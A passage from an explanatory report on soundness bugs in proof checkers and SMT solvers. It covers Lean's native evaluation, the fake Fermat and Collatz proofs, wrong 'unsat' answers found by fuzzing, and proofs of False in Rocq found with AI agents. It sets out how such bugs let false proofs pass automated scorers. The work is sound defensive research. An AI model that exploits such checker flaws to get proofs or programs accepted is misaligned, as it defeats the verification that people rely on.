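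A reviewer can now see each result that a proof takes on trust and can test a doubtful one separately. The kernel also no longer has to run compiled code for these tactics. But the change doesn't make the results more reliable, and a proof with thousands of native computations may have thousands of axioms. Scorers that search for the old axiom by name would miss the new ones. A scorer that allows only the three standard axioms rejects both kinds.

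The Lean Language Reference describes specific uses of native evaluation inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy, because the code they rely on is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it. One example is `bv_decide`, which uses an external solver. The reference describes general use through `native_decide` as riskier, because the person writing the proof chooses what to compute.

### An empty string with something in it

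The second fake proof used this general form. The security company Trail of Bits described it in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The title refers to Fermat's claim that he had a marvellous proof but the margin was too narrow to hold it. The post contrasts the fake proof with a complete formal proof of 13 million lines that Anthropic had announced. Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out a new method of code review with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

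The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. Trail of Bits requested a one-byte piece at an enormously high position, far beyond the end of the text. The logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string, which in the demonstration was "a truly marvelous proof".

The contradiction arises as it did with the array. Lean's ordinary evaluation shows that the piece is empty, while native evaluation shows that it contains the phrase, so an empty string would equal a non-empty one. Lean 4.33.1 accepted the resulting proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and displayed its blue check marks.

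These are the three disagreements side by side:

| Calculation | Logical definition | Compiled version |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1, 2, 3 with a stop at position 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Hanson's value with a replacement attached | `true` | `false` |
| One byte from far beyond the end of a string | empty string | whole string |

The kernel had correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom, so Trail of Bits state that the fault was not in the kernel. When they printed the theorem's axioms, the list contained the three standard ones and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which records the native computation. SafeVerify would have rejected the proof because of this fourth axiom, although it had accepted Hanson's proof. A user who looked only at the check marks would have had no warning about either proof.

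About 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the problem, the Lean developer hargoniX proposed a fix for the more urgent part, which was that the compiled function used memory unsafely. This could affect any program that called the function, even if nobody proved theorems about it. The Lean team merged the fix roughly three hours after the report. The two versions of the function still disagreed until Rob23oba corrected that five days after the report. The repair is in the release candidate 4.34.0-rc1, but every stable version up to 4.33.1 has the fault. A contest that stays on one of those versions to keep old proofs working can still avoid this contradiction by refusing native evaluation.

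## Wrong answers from SAT and SMT solvers

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus rely on the correctness of an SMT solver, much as native evaluation in Lean relies on the correctness of the compiler. If the solver gives a wrong answer, the verifier can accept a faulty program even when the specification is right.

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true. The formula "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true, so it is satisfiable and the solver should answer "sat". If "and not B" is added, no choice of values works, and the right answer is "unsat". An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver answers the same question about formulas that can also contain values such as numbers, strings and arrays. For example, "x > 0 and x < 1" is satisfiable if x can be a fraction but not if x must be a whole number. When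 a solver cannot decide, it answers "unknown".

### From a program to a solver's answer

To prove that a program is always right, a verifier asks the solver for a case in which it goes wrong. This Dafny program should return the larger of two numbers, but its second branch returns `a` instead of `b`:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := a; }
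}
```

For each branch, the verifier has to show that the postcondition holds. A statement it has to prove in this way is a verification condition. For the second branch, it is "if a ≤ b and m = a, then m ≥ a and m ≥ b". The verifier keeps the assumptions, negates the conclusion and asks whether the result is satisfiable. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers, the question looks like this:

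```
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const b Int)
(declare-const m Int)
(assert (<= a b))
(assert (= m a))
(assert (not (and (>= m a) (>= m b))))
(check-sat)
```

The values a = 1, b = 2 and m = 1 satisfy all three assertions. The solver should therefore answer "sat", and the verifier should report an error in the program. But if the solver answers "unsat", the verifier concludes that no counterexample exists and accepts the program. The other possible errors do less harm:

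| Right answer | Solver's answer | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | accepts a faulty program |
| unsat | sat | rejects a correct program |
| either | unknown, or a crash | proves nothing |

In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) call only the first kind, a wrong "unsat", critical. They point out that, besides affecting verifiers, it is the hardest to guard against, because an "unsat" without a proof gives the user nothing to check. A solver that answers "sat" normally also gives a solution, called a model, and anyone can put its values into the formula to see whether they work.

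One wrong "unsat" can also let an entrant prove other false conditions in the same program. If a solver failed on the example above, an entrant could state the false condition as a lemma, "if a ≤ b and m = a, then m ≥ b", and apply it with a = 1, b = 2 and m = 1. The result is 1 ≥ 2, a contradiction from which the verifier can prove any later condition. A real solver is unlikely to fail on this formula, but an entrant can choose a lemma that triggers a bug the solver does have.

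The verifier itself can cause the same problem. If it failed to generate the condition for the second branch, the solver would never receive the formula that exposes the mistake.

### Formulas with a known answer

Fuzzing, which found the bugs in lean-zip, works well for crashes because they are easy to detect. Detecting a wrong "unsat" requires knowing the right answer. In 2020, two groups solved this by constructing formulas whose answers they knew in advance.

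Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combined pairs of formulas. One of their examples works like this:

1. Take two satisfiable formulas, "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1". The first has the solution x = 2, and the second has y = −1.
2. Introduce a new variable z that stands for x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x.
3. Join the formulas with "and", and replace some of the x's and y's by these expressions. One possible result is "x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1".

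The solutions to the two original formulas combine into a solution to the fused formula, x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1. With these values, the four parts become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, which are all true, so any solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. The original formulas are easy to solve separately, but the fused formula requires the solver to handle all three variables together.

Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas takes an extra step. Neither "x > 0 and x < 0" nor "y ≠ y" has a solution, but the same replacement can turn them into "x > 0 and z − y < 0 and z − x ≠ y", which x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy. This happens because the new formula doesn't require z to equal x + y. Winterer and colleagues therefore add the condition z = x + y. They also join the two halves with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both.

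Four months of testing produced 57 bug reports for Z3 and CVC4, two of the leading solvers. The developers confirmed 45 of the bugs and fixed 41. Of the confirmed bugs, 29 led to wrong answers, 24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4. One of the CVC4 bugs appeared in a test that fused two small formulas, with solutions x = −1 and y = −1, using multiplication instead of addition. CVC4 wrongly answered "unsat" because of a mistake in a recent code change.

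STORM, a fuzzer built by Mansur and colleagues, takes an existing formula and picks a value for every variable. It then breaks the formula into parts, works out which are true for those values, and combines them into new parts with "and" and "not". The final formula asserts a selection of the true parts and the negations of false ones. The chosen values therefore satisfy it, so any "unsat" answer reveals a critical bug.

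STORM found 29 such bugs in three of the seven solvers tested, and the developers had fixed 19 by the time of the paper. None of the original formulas had triggered any of them. One bug, in an optional simplification step in Z3, appears with these three assertions:

- not B
- not (not A and B)
- A

Z3 answered "unsat" for constraints that hold when A is true and B is false. It did not make this mistake on the equivalent formula "not B and A". Another bug, in one of Z3's string solvers, went unnoticed for a long time even though the developers were already using fuzzers made for strings.

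Both groups arrived at 29 by coincidence, and the figures are not directly comparable because STORM's bugs are all wrong "unsat" answers, while the semantic-fusion figure includes cases in which a solver answered "sat" to an unsatisfiable formula. STORM also depends on one of the solvers it tests, Z3, to work out which parts of a formula are true. Mansur and colleagues had not come across any bugs in that component.

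Neither figure measures how often a verifier gets a wrong answer. Before describing their results, Winterer and colleagues say that soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 are rare and that users' trust in the two solvers is justified. Fuzzers look for unusual formulas, many of which would never come up in ordinary verification, but these formulas can look realistic. A Z3 developer thought a 194-line formula from STORM had been produced by a tool from his own PhD. Rarity is also less reassuring in a contest, because entrants can run the same fuzzers and submit whatever works.

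### Tests written with a language model

The Yin-Yang project, which grew out of semantic fusion and added other methods, had counted 386 soundness bugs in Z3 by September 2022, of which 256 were fixed. It had also counted 77 across CVC4 and its successor cvc5, of which 68 were fixed.

A newer approach uses language models. Early attempts asked a model to write whole formulas, but about half of these were invalid, and generating millions of them took a lot of computation. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) had GPT-4 write programs that generate formulas. For each theory, such as integers or strings, the model read the documentation, summarized the grammar and wrote a generator in Python. The system tested 20 expressions from each generator and sent any error messages back to the model, for up to ten rounds. It then worked without the model, taking formulas that had triggered bugs in the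 past, cutting out parts and filling the gaps with new expressions.

This produced about ten million formulas, 727 of which triggered a bug. After removing duplicates, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. The reported bugs were of three types:

| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 |
| Right answer "sat", but a wrong solution | 4 | 2 |
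| Wrong "sat" or "unsat" | 3 | 1 |

Four wrong answers is far fewer than the 29 from 2020. Solvers may well have improved, but Once4All's method is also worse at detecting wrong answers. A formula assembled from random parts has no known answer, so Once4All detects an error only if two solvers give different answers. For features that only one solver has, it compares versions of that solver, which may have the same bug.

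Most of the bugs affected only development versions, which is a good reason for a contest to use a stable release. A stable release is not complete protection, as three of the Z3 bugs had been in the solver for more than six years. A contest also cannot safely keep the same release for long. Fuzzing groups send developers a short formula that reproduces each bug, and many of these reports are public, so entrants can look up formulas that an old version gets wrong.

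In January 2026, Z3's developers added *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), a set of instructions for an AI agent to check whether a suspected wrong answer from the solver is real and try to reproduce it.

### How solver contests punish wrong answers

Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) set out the current rules of SMT-COMP, the annual contest for SMT solvers, in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*. The contest groups its problems into divisions, and in each division the solver with the fewest errors ranks first. The number of solved problems matters only when solvers are tied on errors, so a solver with one right answer and no errors beats one with 999 right answers and one error.

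For the overall ranking, each solver gets a score in every division it enters. If the division has N problems and the solver gets n of them right, the score is:

- (n/N)² × log₁₀ N, if it makes no errors;
- −2 × log₁₀ N, if it makes any.

In a division of 1,000 problems, a solver that gives 900 right answers and no wrong ones earns 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 points. A solver that gives 999 right answers and one wrong one loses 6 points, so it would have done better to stay out of the division and get 0. Further errors don't lower its score in this ranking, because the organisers consider a solver untrustworthy for the whole division after one error.

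They did not want the penalty to discourage new solvers, so they calculated when a risky entry would still have a positive expected score. Suppose a solver can solve every problem but has a soundness bug with probability p. Ignoring the factor for division size, its expected score is (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p, which is positive if p is below one third. That may be a sensible balance for a research contest, where a wrong answer does little harm beyond lowering the solver's ranking. A marketplace that pays for proofs could not accept nearly as much risk.

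Other contests treat wrong answers differently. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for problems about weighted sums of true-or-false variables, excludes a solver from the ranking in any category where it gives a wrong answer. CHC-COMP, for solvers that handle a type of logical rule common in program verification, had no agreed penalty after its 2025 round, but its organisers suggested at least marking the wrong results in the tables.

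### When nobody knows the right answer

All these penalties require somebody to know that an answer is wrong. SMT-COMP takes its problems from SMT-LIB, a public library, and the official answer to some of them is "unknown". The rules count any "sat" or "unsat" on such a problem as correct, unless two solvers with no known errors in that division contradict each other, in which case the organisers remove the problem from the results. A solver that wrongly answers "unsat" can therefore get a point if the other solvers fail to solve the problem or make the same mistake. If another reliable solver finds the right answer, the first one loses the point but gets no other penalty.

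CRIL, the laboratory that hosts the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, warns on its results page, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), that "unsatisfiable" answers are "not reliable". A program checks the solution behind every "satisfiable" answer, but for an "unsatisfiable" answer it checks only that no other solver has found a solution.

Agreement between two solvers is strong evidence only if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each gives a wrong "unsat" on one satisfiable formula in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on one in a million. But if the second solver is a modified copy of the first and the error is in the shared code, both are wrong on one in a thousand, and their agreement adds no evidence. SMT-COMP accepts such modified solvers. Even solvers written separately can share an error if their developers misunderstood the standard in the same way.

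SMT-COMP also uses a vote in its track for unsatisfiable cores. A core is a subset of a formula's assertions that contradict each other, and solvers get more points for smaller ones. To check a core, the organisers run other solvers that made no errors in the same division of the main track, and accept the core if more of them answer "unsat" than "sat". They would therefore accept a core on a two-to-one vote even if the dissenting solver had a valid solution, although checking that solution would show that the assertions don't contradict each other.

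Disagreement between solvers is more informative than agreement, because at least one solver must be wrong. After solvers contradicted each other in CHC-COMP 2025, Martin Blicha worked out the right answers and wrote a justification for each change. In the 2026 track that requires solvers to supply models as well, the organisers count an answer only if at least one SMT solver has confirmed the model, according to their preliminary results.

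### Checking a certificate

The main remedy is to require a certificate for "unsat" as well. The solver writes down a proof that the formula has no solution, and a small separate program checks each step. A solver bug then does no harm if the checker rejects the faulty proof. The SMT-COMP version of SMTInterpol (2026) checks its own proofs and models before it answers, except for "sat" answers to formulas with "for all" or "there exists". *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, describes work on rebuilding solvers' proofs inside the proof assistant Isabelle. But the certificate covers only the formula. The checker may still have a bug, the parser may misread the formula, or the verifier may have translated the program wrongly. The overflow in Lean's runtime shows how a wrong translation could matter. If a verifier treated the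 array size n as an unlimited whole number, "n + 24 < n" would be unsatisfiable, and the solver could supply a correct proof of that. But n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 is a solution in the 64-bit arithmetic that the program uses.

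## Seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq, found with an AI model

Proof assistants can have soundness bugs just as solvers can. In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for them. He asked for proofs of `False` in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel, and in two external checkers for Lean proofs, Nanoda and lean4lean. The model worked as a team of agents for about 72 hours of computing, with a list of earlier bugs and tips from experts. The agents found this many proofs of `False`:

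| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| Nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The search also uncovered other bugs. A proof of `False` is easy to confirm because anyone can run the checker and see whether it accepts the file. In most bug hunting, someone first has to work out whether odd behaviour is a bug.

These counts do not rank the checkers by safety, because the tips for Rocq were more precise. Finding nothing in 72 hours also doesn't show that a checker is sound. Patrick Hulin later found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The bugs in Nanoda and lean4lean matter too, because Leo de Moura's argument for running several kernels depends on the kernels not failing on the same proof.

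Most of the seven Rocq bugs were in two parts of the system, the guard checker and the module system.

### Functions that never finish

The guard checker is the part of Rocq's kernel that makes sure recursive functions terminate. These three lines switch it off and prove a contradiction:

```coq
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint boom (x : nat) {struct x} : False := boom x.
Definition contradiction : False := boom 0.
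```

*Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) gives the function `boom`, which takes a natural number and is supposed to return a proof of `False`. Its body calls `boom` again with the same number. Rocq, like Lean, treats statements as types, and the types match because the inner call would also return a proof of `False`. The function never returns, but without the guard checker Rocq accepts `boom 0` as a proof of `False`.

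With the guard checker on, Rocq rejects the second line because `boom` calls itself on the same x it received. The annotation `{struct x}` names the argument that has to shrink, and each recursive call must receive a smaller part of it. For example, a function that receives 3 may call itself on 2, then on 1 and 0, where it has to stop.

This simple rule would exclude many useful functions, such as some with one recursive function inside another. Rocq's developers have therefore changed it repeatedly. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in 1994. Pierre Boutillier relaxed it in 2012, Maxime Dénès tightened it in 2014, and Hugo Herbelin tightened it in 2022 and relaxed it again in 2024. The resulting code is about 1,000 lines long and, according to Tan and Forster, has no exact specification. Lean's kernel has no such component. It accepts recursion only in a fixed form, and other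 software translates the user's functions into that form.

The security company VulnCheck credits Stérin with two guard-checker bugs, along with Jonathan Brossard of the company MOABI. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one that involves a function f with two helper functions, g and h, defined inside it. If a helper always passes a value along unchanged, the guard checker can keep treating that value as smaller than f's argument. To find out whether the value changes, it looked only at calls from a helper to itself. When g and h call each other but never themselves, there are no such calls, so it treated every value as unchanged. In a simplified example:

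1. f receives 5 and passes 4 to g. The guard checker records this value as smaller than f's argument.
2. g adds 1 and passes 5 to h.
3. h calls f with 5, and everything starts again.

The guard checker should reject the call in step 3, but it still had the value recorded as smaller because it did not inspect the calls between helpers. With a function that never terminates, one can define a number that equals its own successor. No natural number does, so `False` follows. The fault first appeared in version 8.20, from 2024. Herbelin's relaxation that year dealt with these same unchanged values, so it probably introduced the fault.

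The other bug, in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, involves a recursive function that passes itself to a second function as an argument. The second function can then call the first on a value that has not shrunk. If the second function is an ordinary definition, the guard checker unfolds it, sees the call and rejects it. But if the second function is also recursive, the guard checker did not follow the call. An entrant could use this to define a statement T that means the same as "T implies `False`":

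1. Suppose T has a proof. It is also a proof that T implies `False`, so applying it to itself gives `False`.
2. This shows that T implies `False`. But that is what T says, so T now has a proof.
3. By step 1, `False` follows.

Neither proof needs an axiom, a plugin or an unsafe setting. `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's axiom-printing command, lists no assumptions for either. A scorer that relied on a list of permitted axioms would accept both.

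### Faults between modules

A module is a named collection of definitions and proofs, and a module type is an interface that lists what a module must contain. A functor is a module that takes another module as a parameter. For example, a sorting library can be written as a functor and applied to any module that supplies a type and a way of ordering its elements. Rocq checks the functor against the interface and doesn't recheck all its proofs for each use.

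This saves work, but the kernel must check that each module fits the interface. Suppose an interface specifies a number x equal to 4, and a functor uses this to prove that x = 4. Applying the functor to a module in which x is 0 would then produce a proof that 0 = 4.

Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the project's public list of serious bugs, records a gap like this in versions 8.11 to 8.18. If an interface named one of Rocq's built-in types or operations, the kernel treated whatever the module supplied as equal to that type or operation. The developer Gaëtan Gilbert found the mistake, and version 8.19 corrected it.

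When the kernel fills the gap in a functor, it must also replace every reference to the missing module, including those in its records of which names stand for the same object. The code updated only part of these records, so some definitions still pointed to a name that did not exist outside the functor, and this led to a contradiction. Pierre-Marie Pédrot repaired the code in 2025.

Another bug Gilbert found involves universes, into which Rocq, like Lean, sorts types. A user can switch off the universe check inside a module, and Rocq should switch it back on when the module ends. VulnCheck explains that Rocq restored the main setting but left a second copy of it switched off. The command that queries the setting then reported that the check was on, while the kernel still accepted types that broke the rules. Hurkens' paradox, a known construction, turns such types into a proof of `False`.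 No fix was available when *CVE-2026-72714* appeared in OSV, a public database of software flaws, in August 2026.

`Print Assumptions` does not reveal this bug either. It can also miss a module's use of unsafe settings when Rocq copies a definition from that module into a functor. The developer Jason Gross found this fault, and VulnCheck reports that Rocq's standalone checker, coqchk (now rocqchk), rejects the resulting file. In the Rocq forum discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, participants recommended coqchk because `Print Assumptions` can mishandle modules, and one said that modules had accounted for a large share of the bugs. But coqchk shares much of its code with the kernel, and the bug with built-in operations affected both.

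### Two decades of critical bugs

Coq's list goes back to version 8.0, from 2004. As of version 8.20 it had 49 fixed bugs, one more that nobody could probably exploit, and six that were still open. The fixed ones fall into these groups:

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Computing with terms and comparing them | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 |
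| Module system | 5 |
| Record fields | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Five of them, in three of these groups, concern the guard checker. The largest group includes a mix-up in types with more than 256 constructors, the basic forms an object of a type can take. Another bug in that group came from translating names into OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. Different names could get the same translation, so Rocq treated `True` and `False` as identical.

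The developers of MetaRocq, a project that checks Rocq with Rocq, once estimated that people had found about one critical bug a year. The list suggests more than two a year, although it includes bugs that cause trouble only with a particular axiom. The rate had also risen before Stérin's experiment. Rocq's changelog for version 9.1, from September 2025, lists four repairs to the guard checker and Pédrot's repair to functors. All five concern contradictions, one of which arises only if the user assumes propositional extensionality, the principle that Lean calls `propext`.

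By any of these measures, seven proofs of `False` in 72 hours is a lot. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, because people found most of the earlier bugs without days of systematic searching, and the agents started from a list of what others had found. Contest entrants could also start from such a list and search systematically.

The risk ratings on the list mostly assume an honest user. One early guard-checker bug, which probably lasted from the mid-1990s until Bruno Barras fixed it in 2008, is described as unlikely to be hit by chance. An open bug is rated "none" because triggering it requires a specially made compiled file, but someone in a contest may well make one.

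Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's original author Lawrence Paulson wrote that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that for all he knew a monstrous new one would turn up the next day. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a bug in Isabelle that let users define a type T and a truth value c in terms of each other. T contained `True` and c, and c was the statement that T has more than one element. If c is true, T contains only `True`, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked each definition for circularity but did not check for a loop through both.

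### What the Rocq team fixed, and what MetaRocq leaves open

Rocq's developers responded quickly to the two guard-checker reports, numbers 21682 and 21683 in Rocq's public tracker. Yann Leray's repair for both is number 21684, so he submitted it before anyone opened another report or proposal. The repair became part of version 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026) announced on 30 March.

The repair reached users at different times. VulnCheck's public entries for the two bugs date from 24 August, almost five months after the release, and rate them medium severity, 6.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed its report on the second bug only on 6 October, with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

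Version 9.2.0 also had a guard-checker bug, which Leray himself found. It involves a function that converts its argument from one type to another that is provably equal. The conversion can corrupt the guard checker's record of which parts count as smaller, and a second function that calls the first inherits the record without a new check. This proof of `False` needs two axioms, but they are consistent with each other. When OSV published *CVE-2026-72704* in August, a proposed fix had not yet been merged.

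MetaRocq seems like the obvious remedy. It describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a type checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. But it takes the guard checker as given. Its theorems hold for any guard checker with a few basic properties, for example that a definition stays acceptable after a step of computation. They also assume that every computation in the logic comes to an end. With that assumption, Tan and Forster explain, Rocq's consistency follows in three steps:

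1. A proof of `False` could be computed until nothing was left to simplify.
2. The result would still be a proof of `False`.
3. It would have to begin with one of the constructors of `False`. But `False` has none, so no such proof exists.

This argument fails at step 1 for `boom 0`, because computing it never ends. A faulty guard checker can therefore invalidate the assumption behind the argument. MetaRocq's verified checker also leaves out the module system, so its correctness proof does not cover the other main source of Stérin's bugs.

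Tan and Forster have begun to close the first gap by rewriting the guard checker in Rocq. A faithful copy has the same mistakes as the original, so the next steps are to state exactly which functions the checker should accept and to prove that it accepts no others. They then hope to show that Rocq is consistent if a simpler system is. They will still need some assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Rocq cannot prove its own consistency.

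MetaRocq's developers have run into this problem themselves. The release notes for MetaRocq's *v1.4 9.0.1* list changes needed after corrections to the guard checker, including one to "fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker". Presumably nobody had used the hole on purpose, so people can run into such faults by chance.

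## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and Lean's kernel bugs of summer 2026

In March 2026, Leo de Moura argued that a bug in one Lean kernel is not enough to get a false proof accepted, because an exploit has to work on every independent kernel at once. Slides from Lean (2026), dated 4 June, add that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean's official kernel and an external checker accepted.

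### Four kernels from two families

The slides name four kernels:

| Kernel | Language | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | written by Lean's developers |
| nanoda | Rust | written independently by Chris Bailey |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro's port of the official kernel |
| nanobruijn | Rust | modified copy of nanoda |

These checkers are less independent than the list suggests. The page *Checker "lean4lean"* in the Lean Kernel Arena warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". According to the Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, nanobruijn is a modified version of nanoda that mainly changes how variables are represented. A mistake in nanoda's other rules could easily be in both.

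The Lean Kernel Arena is a website where anyone can submit a kernel. It runs every kernel on the same exported proofs, some valid and some deliberately invalid, and publishes the results. For comparison, it also runs dummy checkers, such as one that accepts every proof.

One of the invalid files records an old bug in nanoda involving inductive types, which are defined by listing their constructors. The natural numbers, for example, have two constructors, zero and successor. For each inductive type, Lean generates a recursor, a function that handles each constructor in turn. The recursor for the natural numbers takes a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1.

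An exported proof includes the recursor's rules, which a checker should compare with rules it derives itself. As the Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains, nanoda accidentally compared the exported rules with themselves, so it accepted any rules. The test file contains a false rule that always returns the result for zero. Checkers use built-in code for arithmetic on specific numbers, which still gives the right answers, but they apply the false rule to unknown numbers. Combining the two produces a proof of `False`. Nanoda now rejects the file.

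### The disproof

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

Kumar's repository claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. He had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, he used the bug "cheekily" in launching his company, which relies on a different proof checker, and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating.

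On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the lean-zip bugs, reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix ready one hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. By then the exploit had been public for three days, during which a marketplace that used only the official kernel could have paid for an invalid proof of any statement.

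### A label that nobody checked

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees is nested because `Tree` appears inside `List Tree`. To process such a definition, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, here one for lists of trees, and defines it together with `Tree`. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, found that the kernel does this translation, having assumed that the elaborator did it in advance.

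Here is a nested definition with a number attached:

```lean
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labelled α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

`Labelled α n` is a type whose members each contain one object of type `α`. The number `n` is part of the type's name, but the constructor `mk` does not store it or anything that depends on it. Such a parameter is called phantom. In the kernel's translation, the label disappears:

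```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : LabelledTree → Tree
inductive LabelledTree where
  | mk : Tree → LabelledTree
end
```

The kernel checked this version, which no longer contains the 7. If the original had `true` in place of the 7, the translation would be the same, so the kernel would accept a definition with a truth value where a number belongs. The rest of the kernel relies on accepted definitions being free of such mistakes. With a carefully chosen label, an entrant could exploit this to prove `False`.

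Typing `Labelled Tree true` in a Lean file gives an error, because the elaborator checks the label. The exploit therefore needs a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel. This keeps ordinary users from making the mistake by accident, but does not protect a contest that allows metaprograms. Comparator does not help either, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). A wrong label can be exported as text like any other expression, unlike Hanson's malformed number, which became an ordinary number when Lean exported it.

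### How the same proof passed nanoda

nanoda did check the labels of nested types, but it had a different bug. A projection is an expression that reads a field from a structure, such as the first half of a pair. It names the kind of structure it expects, and nanoda did not verify that name.

Kumar's proof used both gaps. The label was an invalid projection, so the official kernel never checked it, while the old version of nanoda checked it and accepted it. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

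Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested instead that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

Exploits for the official kernel and nanoda are usually harder to combine in one file than this, because each kernel rejects the false step meant for the other. The unchecked label avoided this problem because it could hold anything that nanoda would accept, with no effect on the official kernel. Lean's developers warned that other bugs in external checkers could be used in the same way.

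### A security advisory that disagrees

Jonathan Brossard of MOABI warned a security mailing list on 2 August. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) gives a proof of 0 = 1 that depends on no axioms and that `leanchecker` also accepts. His account differs from the release notes in two ways.

Brossard attributes the bug to a missing check on the structure named in a projection, combined with a hash collision, in which two different expressions have the same hash code. Lean's notes and de Moura's postmortem attribute the official kernel's bug to the unchecked phantom parameters, and describe the missing check on projections as a separate bug in nanoda. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* later combined the two explanations, and described the hash collision as a way to reach the flaw, not its cause. Brossard had some basis for pointing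 to projections, because Lean 4.33.0 also made the official kernel compare their names more strictly, a change that Lean's developers list as hardening (an additional safeguard).

Version 4.32.2, which fixed the bug, had been available for five days when Brossard wrote that no stable release contained a fix. Organisers who followed the mailing list might have switched to an unfinished nightly build unnecessarily. VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, plus the test release 4.33.0-rc1, whereas Brossard listed versions up to 4.31.0.

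Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of such cases, "This is going to keep happening." De Moura thought AI systems were very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

### Placeholders, names and universe levels

Version 4.32.1, released six days before the Collatz fix, repaired the bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. To check a statement about every number x, a kernel introduces a temporary placeholder for x, which should be gone by the time the declaration is finished. Lean's kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The bug did not put Comparator users at risk, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) describe the danger as small because the exploit needs a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program has more direct ways to cheat.

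The Collatz case led to a wider review of the kernel. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth possible one. Only two of the five could mislead Comparator, the phantom parameter and a bug involving universe levels. Propositions have level 0 and follow special rules, but the kernel did not detect that some complicated level expressions can equal 0.

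Another bug was a name clash. When the kernel creates an auxiliary type for a nested definition, it gives the type a name containing `_nested`. A metaprogram could use such a name for something else, so the kernel now rejects these names in declarations it receives.

### Two logic bugs found with OpenAI's models

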